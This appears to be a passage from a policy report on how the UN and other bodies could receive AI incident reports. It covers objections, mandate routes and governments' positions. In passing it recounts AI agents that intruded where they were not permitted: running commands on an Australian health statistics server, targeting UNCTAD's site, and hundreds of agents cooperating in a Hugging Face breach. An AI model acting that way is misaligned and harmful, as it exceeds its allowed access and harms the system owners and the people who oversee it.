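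It took almost eleven years to get from the first mention to a working list, which then covered fewer than half of the UN's members. Governments had still not agreed on a standard message template when the talks ended in 2025.

Slow negotiation can also weaken what governments eventually agree to. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. A reporting threshold that needed the consent of all 193 UN members would probably be very weak.

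Once a channel exists, however, nobody has to negotiate each message. In the 2024 test, the UN's disarmament office emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The WHO, also a UN agency, alerted every government to COVID-19 within five days of first hearing about it. Most of the three-month delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI told Australia. If a UN office had then taken two days to forward the news, those two extra days would have been annoying but minor.

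The UN's slowness is a much stronger objection to having it lead emergency response than to having it receive incident reports. The worst of the Hugging Face intrusion was over before governments could have agreed on who was in charge.

### The UN lacks staff and money

Mishra and Manger, one of whom works on AI governance at the German foreign office, report that the UN's digital technology office had secured "only a handful of posts" and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The UN was also cutting its workforce significantly. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), the law professor David Kaye had already called the UN's key institutions "badly under-resourced". According to Dominioni, governments raised similar doubts about the UN's capacity and budget when they first discussed the cyber directory, and the United States and China were among those that hesitated.

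The UN could plausibly afford to forward warnings, but it is in no position to investigate frontier developers. Keeping one person on duty at all hours to forward warnings takes up to six staff, who would cost $1.2 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. METR's brief review of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of computing. One such review a month would cost $4.8 million a year in computing alone, four times as much as the duty staff.

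Voluntary funding is another problem, because the General Assembly allows companies to contribute to the Panel and the Dialogue. Mishra and Manger want safeguards to stop technology companies from gaining political influence through their contributions. The simplest safeguard for an incident desk would be to refuse money from any company whose incidents it might have to report.

Some governments that would receive the warnings are short of resources too. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, supports the cyber directory but told a UN meeting in 2026 that small administrations often run every such channel "through the same handful of officials", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It asked the UN to explain which channel serves which purpose and not to duplicate what already works. This is a good reason to send AI warnings to contacts that governments already have, since a second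 list would add work in the countries least able to handle it.

### Governments would use reports as accusations

An incident report is partly an admission, which rivals can use against the government that made it. If the United States told the UN that an American AI agent had hacked a foreign hospital, a rival could read the report aloud in the Security Council. China would run the same risk with its own reports, so each government would soon report as little as possible. Kaye described the UN's political bodies in 2024 as "riven by crises", and relations between the major powers remain difficult. A similar dispute has already arisen over the cyber directory, which some governments didn't want used for political assessments of other states' behaviour. Dominioni's examples include Russia as well as the European Union and the United Kingdom.

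They went ahead with the directory anyway, because they could agree on a channel for messages without agreeing on who was to blame. An AI notice could work the same way. It would describe the kind of system involved, what it did and how to stop it, without assessing any government's conduct. Most reports would concern a company's mistake rather than a government's action, and the resolution's non-military limit would exclude some of the most contentious cases.

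None of this would stop a determined government, but governments can make accusations without a reporting system. Australia's prime minister did not need one to disclose the Medicare breach, which he did in New York on the day of the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Technical agencies have the same problem. Iran has used its IAEA reports to name the countries it blames for military strikes, and the OPCW spent years defending its findings on Douma. The risk is probably greater at UN headquarters, where a country's diplomats can take a notice from one committee and immediately raise it in another.

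### Other systems already do the work

An AI system can fail in a car, a hospital or a bank, and each of those industries may already have a regulator that takes reports. The Royal Society workshop note gives the example of a driverless car crash, which could count as both an AI incident and a transport incident. It suggests that strengthening existing regulators might do more good than creating separate AI reporting, and says the purpose of reporting to the UN "remains unclear". Kerry and colleagues defend overlapping networks because information can take the fastest route and the system keeps working if one part fails. The UN's record of break-ins is another good reason to keep more than one route open.

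Existing systems still leave a large gap. The OECD offers a common reporting form and a database built from news stories, but nobody is required to send it warnings. National regulators mostly protect their own populations, and Kaye observes that Western and Chinese rules offer little protection to people outside those jurisdictions.

The usual evidence for this gap is that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives that the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined in 2024. The sample left out the UN's own initiatives, including a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so a country could be among the 118 and still have taken part in those. None of the seven was a warning service either, so joining all of them would not have got a country warned of an incident. But the figure does show which governments are likely to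 be missing when a smaller group decides whom to warn.

Australia is a better test because it belongs to both the OECD and the international network of government AI safety institutes. Its government still heard about the Medicare breach months late. UN membership would not have helped if OpenAI had said nothing, but membership of these smaller groups did not help either.

A hub also saves a lot of work. If all 193 UN members wanted a direct line to one another, they would need:

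193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 lines

With a hub, the 193 UN member states need only 193 links, one each. Without one, even if only five developer states sent warnings, each would have to keep 192 foreign contacts up to date. Kerry and colleagues object to consolidating AI governance in one place. This is a sound reason not to make the UN the only recipient of reports, but it does not rule out the UN as one hub among several.

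### Which objections are really about the UN?

| Objection | Does it apply outside the UN? | Tasks it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries dominate frontier AI | Yes, to any international body | Investigation and verification |
| Wide membership spreads secrets | Yes, to any body with many members | Investigation, verification and detailed pooling |
| Procedure is slow | Less, if the body is small | Emergency response, and agreeing any new rule |
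| Staff and money are short | Partly, since a new agency would also need funding | Investigation and verification |
| Reports become accusations | Yes, but the UN is more exposed | Any task that assigns blame |
| Other systems do the work | Yes | Pooling |

The objections that apply mainly to the UN are that it is slow, short of money and politically exposed. A well-funded agency with 20 members could avoid much of the delay and the money trouble, but it would leave out most of the countries that need the warnings. Duplication is a fair objection to a UN database of every AI failure, since the OECD and others already keep lists. But nobody else provides a warning service for AI, so duplication is a weak objection to a UN one.

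### Dividing the work

These results point to an arrangement in which a small technical body receives the full reports and keeps the sensitive details, while the UN circulates warnings and lessons. The Royal Society workshop note similarly suggests that a UN-level body could be a "hub for knowledge transfer" instead of leading the response.

| Task | Technical body | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
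| Notification | Takes the full report, tells the affected state, drafts a short notice | Sends the notice to every country's contact point |
| Pooling | Compares detailed reports | Publishes lessons and totals |
| Investigation | Sends observers to national inquiries | Circulates the findings |
| Verification | Only what its members agree to by treaty | None |

In the Medicare breach, for example, a five-day reporting deadline would have given the technical body OpenAI's full report by 17 August 2026, and the body could have told Australia the next day. Within a week, the UN could have sent every government a notice like this: "An AI agent ran its own commands on a government health statistics server through a public web page, without needing a password. Check similar pages, and their logs since June." The notice would not name Australia or OpenAI, or reveal the commands.

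The handover from the technical body to the UN is the weak point, because the UN would have nothing to circulate if the body's members preferred to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. The deadline for the short notice should therefore run automatically from the day the body receives the report. The UN desk should also be able to take reports directly from affected states and outside researchers, and it should publish how long each notice took to reach it.

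A body with only developer states as members would give the most information to the governments that already have it, the imbalance that Kaye and the Advisory Body complain about. A few seats for states without frontier developers, rotating among the regions, would help, but the body would still have to stay small to limit the risk of leaks.

It may also be impossible to get the United States and China into the same technical body. The network of AI safety institutes is an obvious place to start, but China is not among the members that Mishra and Manger list. The UN half could work with two technical bodies, one on each side, as long as both used the same short form for their notices. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing could then carry details that neither government wanted to share more widely. Pooling would be less effective because nobody would see both sets of detailed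 reports, but countries would still get their warnings.

The UN could start forwarding warnings before any technical body exists. Intrusions by AI agents are already computer-security incidents, so governments could report them to one another through their contacts in the cyber directory. This would not work for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because that involves no intrusion, and the cybersecurity official who received the notice might not know whom to call in the health ministry.

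## How could an international body be given the mandate, and who supports it?

Governments could use any of five ways to give an international body the job of receiving AI incident reports. The quickest would rely on volunteers. Only the Security Council could oblige every country at once, but two of its permanent members, the United States and Russia, want AI to stay under national control. In autumn 2026 many people asked for common definitions or faster notification, but few said who should receive the reports.

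### Five routes

| Route | Who has to agree | What it can impose | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | A UN office, and a request that states report | Register of space launches, 1961 |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | A duty on every UN member | Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, 2004 |
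| Treaty creating an agency | Each state that joins | Reporting, inspections and fees, for members only | IAEA Statute, 1956 |
| New task for an existing organisation | Its governing body | Whatever its founding treaty allows | IAEA trafficking database, 1995 |
| Political compact | The governments that sign | Nothing a court could enforce | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |

None of these routes would bind OpenAI or Anthropic directly. Each works through governments, which would then have to make their own companies report.

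The UN General Assembly can create and fund UN offices and instruct the Secretary-General, but it can only make recommendations to governments. A resolution could open an incident desk and ask every country to report incidents to it, but governments would not be legally required to comply.

A mandate without legal force may be enough if the right countries cooperate. In 1961 the UN General Assembly asked states to tell the UN what they launched into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then launching anything, began sending lists the next year. A treaty made registration compulsory in 1976. As with frontier AI, two countries held nearly all the information, and the early register worked without legal force because both were willing to contribute.

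The United States could not stop the Assembly from opening an AI incident desk. In September 2026, it and a few other states blocked consensus on a non-binding declaration on pandemics, but the Assembly adopted the text by 153 votes to 3 the next month (allAfrica, 2026). However, an AI desk created over US objections would depend on reports about American companies, and the US government would have no obligation to send them.

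The UN Security Council could give the mandate through a decision, which UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out. In 2004, resolution 1540 ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It also set up a committee to receive states' reports on what they had done. A similar resolution could order every state to make AI developers report serious incidents.

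The Security Council normally imposes duties like these only after it identifies a threat to international peace. An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen might qualify, but an agent that read program files on a health statistics server probably would not. This route therefore suits a short list of extreme events and would not cover most near misses.

An existing organisation could take on incident reporting as a new task, and it would already have staff, a budget and contacts in most capitals. The WHO and ICAO can adopt rules that bind their members unless they opt out, but only on health and aviation. No UN agency has a similar power over AI agents that break into computers. Voluntary schemes are easier to add. The IAEA, for example, started its trafficking database without a new treaty.

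In a **political compact**, governments make promises to one another that are not legally binding. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments from both sides of the Cold War promised 21 days' notice of any military exercise with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and agreed to accept inspections without a right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year.

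So an agreement without legal force can later gain real checks, though this took 11 years. Satellites could also already see large troop movements, which made exercises harder to hide, whereas outsiders have no comparable view of what AI agents do inside a developer's network.

### How long a treaty takes

The IAEA took almost three years and eight months to create. President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, so the United States began drafting with its allies. The Soviet government joined the talks in 1955, and 12 countries revised the draft early the next year. In October 1956 a conference of 81 countries argued over safeguards before approving the Statute. India objected that inspections would fall mainly on countries that needed outside help. The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957.

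If governments had started work on an AI agency at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 and moved as quickly as they did in founding the IAEA, the agency's treaty would take effect in May 2030. Inspections would come later, as the IAEA's board did not approve its first safeguards rules until 1961.

Even that pace looks optimistic, because the United States, which proposed the IAEA when it had the most advanced nuclear industry, now has the most advanced AI industry and opposes global governance of AI. The IAEA also offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. An AI agency might need a similar bargain, such as access to computing power and training for countries that agree to its rules.

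A treaty that only required notification could be much quicker, as the nuclear notification treaty was after Chernobyl. An AI treaty could also take effect with only three members, but three states without a frontier developer would have little to report to each other. The IAEA's founders dealt with a similar problem by requiring 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. An AI treaty could require ratification by either the United States or China. Requiring both would let either country prevent the treaty from taking effect.

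The treaty should also leave its technical thresholds to an annex that members can change by vote, because any definition of a frontier model written in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2030.

### Two openings in 2027

Resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, gives governments two chances to discuss a mandate without calling a new conference.

Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. They must consider the summary of the 2026 meeting, which did not list incident reporting among the areas of convergence, and this puts it at a disadvantage. But they must also consider contributions from others, so Costa Rica, a company or a research group could send them a draft definition of an AI incident. Governments could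 agree, for example, that near misses count and that every country should name a contact point. Such an agreement would not be binding, but it would mean later negotiations didn't have to start by defining terms.

The results then go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the UN General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may use the review to decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. This is the best scheduled opportunity to add a reporting function. In one extra paragraph, the Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to accept voluntary notices, forward urgent ones and publish yearly totals.

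Reopening the mandate carries some risk, since governments that dislike the Panel could try to narrow or end it. If governments agreed to expand the mandate, the current members could do some of the work before their terms end in February 2029.

António Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so a new Secretary-General will be in office by then. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that continuing his AI initiatives will be a key task for his successor. The four he announced at the Geneva Dialogue concern child safety, help for countries that lack AI skills, a fund for AI, and environmental transparency. A successor who wanted an incident desk would have to propose it almost from scratch and would need governments to pay for it.

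### What the Security Council heard

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

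Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. The Panel's reports are not supposed to prescribe policy, so he was presumably giving his own opinion. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Sam Altman wanted accurate and rapid systems for classifying and reporting incidents. He did not name an organisation to receive the reports or set a deadline for sending them, as 林 (2026) points out in *AI事故誰通報？*. In a policy paper published two days earlier, OpenAI had been more specific about standards. It suggested shared severity levels and reporting thresholds, and rules for when staff must step in as AI does more of the work of developing its successors. It also said that these standards should not amount to licensing or compulsory review before release, and that each government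 should decide whether to put them into law.

OpenAI's paper proposes that the United States lead the work through national AI safety institutes, industry groups and standards bodies. 林 lists ten countries whose institutions OpenAI mentions, from Kenya to Japan, and China is not among them. The plan could produce a good common reporting form, but it would leave out China, the second most important country in AI development.

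Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made three proposals, according to Xinhua:

- narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments;
- global standards for testing models, together with a notification system for incidents "significant to global security".

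His request for verification goes further than Altman's, because checking a commitment requires someone with access to the models. His threshold for notification is high, however. The Hugging Face breach might have met it, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, but the Medicare breach probably would not have.

Both chief executives have a business interest in a single international standard. It would be cheaper for their companies than dozens of national ones, and if companies helped write it, it might require less of them than a law would. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, but governments should not let developers set the reporting threshold alone.

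UNCTAD, whose statistics site OpenAI's agents had targeted, called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News. This is a stronger demand than any of the three above, and it would need national laws, a treaty or a Security Council decision. UNCTAD is an unusual advocate because it is both a victim and part of the UN, which might receive the reports.

The day before the Council meeting, Guterres asked governments to work towards a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In Barbados on 23 November, he again called for a framework with independent oversight. Oversight could include incident reports, but it could equally mean audits or expert reviews, and a Secretary-General cannot create any of these without governments.

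### Where governments stand

**The United States** opposes global governance of AI but accepts some exchange of information about incidents. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

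President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the Assembly in September 2026, according to Global Times. The next day, Kratsios warned the Council against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance".

Yet within days the same government agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents. Economic officials from the two countries had discussed early warnings of threats before the presidents met, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House seems to object more to giving an international organisation authority over American companies than to telling a foreign government about an incident. It might tolerate a UN desk that only forwarded short notices, but it clearly would not accept an agency with inspectors.

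The channel still needs agreed terms and procedures. The White House announcement refers to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while Beijing's refers to "AI incidents". *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the research organisation IAPS, sets out four tasks for such an arrangement: agreeing on definitions, exchanging information routinely, setting notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterwards. If Washington and Beijing did all four, they would have a working model that other countries could join or copy.

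**China** supports a larger role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China gives up little by supporting such broad positions while the United States blocks stronger measures. A better test of its support would be whether Beijing let an international body receive a report on a Chinese developer.

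Russia told the UN Security Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia and the United States can each veto a binding resolution, so the Council cannot provide the mandate for now. Liberia argued at the same meeting that the Council should not wait for a collapse before acting, but Liberia cannot override a veto.

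**The European Union** already requires some incident reports under its own law. At the UN, it has focused on the Panel's scientific independence and keeping companies and civil society in the Dialogue. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. France goes further than the EU's joint statements. Its foreign minister urged the Council to set common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

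**Developing countries** mostly ask for a share in AI and in decisions about it. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that include them fairly. It regretted that anyone had called a vote on the Panel's members. In August 2025 it listed sovereignty among its principles and called for robust help to build countries' own skills. Many of these governments would gain from warnings, but a proposal that offered them only a duty to report would leave out most of what they want. The bloc's emphasis on sovereignty also suggests that some would resist inspections, even though most would have little to inspect.

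**Britain** plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a political agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 is a promising forum because its members include the United States, China, the EU and the African Union, and because the United States and China have already agreed on related principles there. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina in 2026. General principles are much easier to sign than a promise to disclose incidents within five days, so the British draft will need a deadline and a named recipient for incident reports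 if it is to change what companies do.

### A divided vote in November

Even a resolution about the UN's existing AI work can split governments. In November 2026, Russia proposed a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

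A simple majority was enough. But the Assembly needs two-thirds of the yes and no votes on important questions, which include the budget. With 136 such votes, the threshold would be 91:

79 ÷ (79 + 57) ≈ 58%

If governments voted the same way on money for an incident desk, the desk would get none.

The objections had little to do with incidents. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their concerns mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the 2027 Dialogue. A proposal for an incident desk could avoid much of this opposition if it went through the scheduled consultations, came from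 countries on good terms with both the EU and the Group of 77, and included travel and training funds. Costa Rica would be a plausible sponsor, since it helped negotiate the 2025 resolution that passed without a vote.

### Common standards or a place to send reports?

Many of these requests sound alike, but a common standard lets two governments compare their incident records, while a body that receives reports can tell one government what happened in another's territory.

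| Who | What they asked for | How close is it to a receiving body? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Common definition and shared reporting mechanism | Close, though a mechanism could also link national systems |
| Sam Altman | Rapid classification and reporting, common standards | Not very close, as he named no recipient |
| Dario Amodei | Verification, testing standards and a notification system | Fairly close, but only for the gravest incidents |
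| UNCTAD | Mandatory reporting | Close, since a mandatory report needs a recipient |
| António Guterres | Risk framework with independent oversight | Possible, depending on what oversight covers |
| United Kingdom | Compact with disclosure of incidents and independent checks | Possible, if the compact names a recipient |
| France | Common rules and a global mechanism within the UN | Possible, depending on the mechanism's tasks |
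| China | UN-centred cooperation, and a channel with Washington | The channel carries reports, but only between two states |
| United States | The same channel, and no global governance | Opposed to any body with authority over AI |
| Group of 77 and China | Fair inclusion and help with skills | Not close, though many members would benefit |

Even a completely successful standard could leave an affected state uninformed. If OpenAI and Australia had used the same severity scale in 2026, they would have agreed on the severity of the Medicare breach, but only after Australia heard about it.

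Altman and Amodei both told the Council that they wanted incidents reported internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a treaty to send a short notice to every country their agents affect, with a copy to the UN. If they did so for a year, diplomats at the 2027 review could count the notices and judge how useful they had been and whether any had caused harm by leaking.
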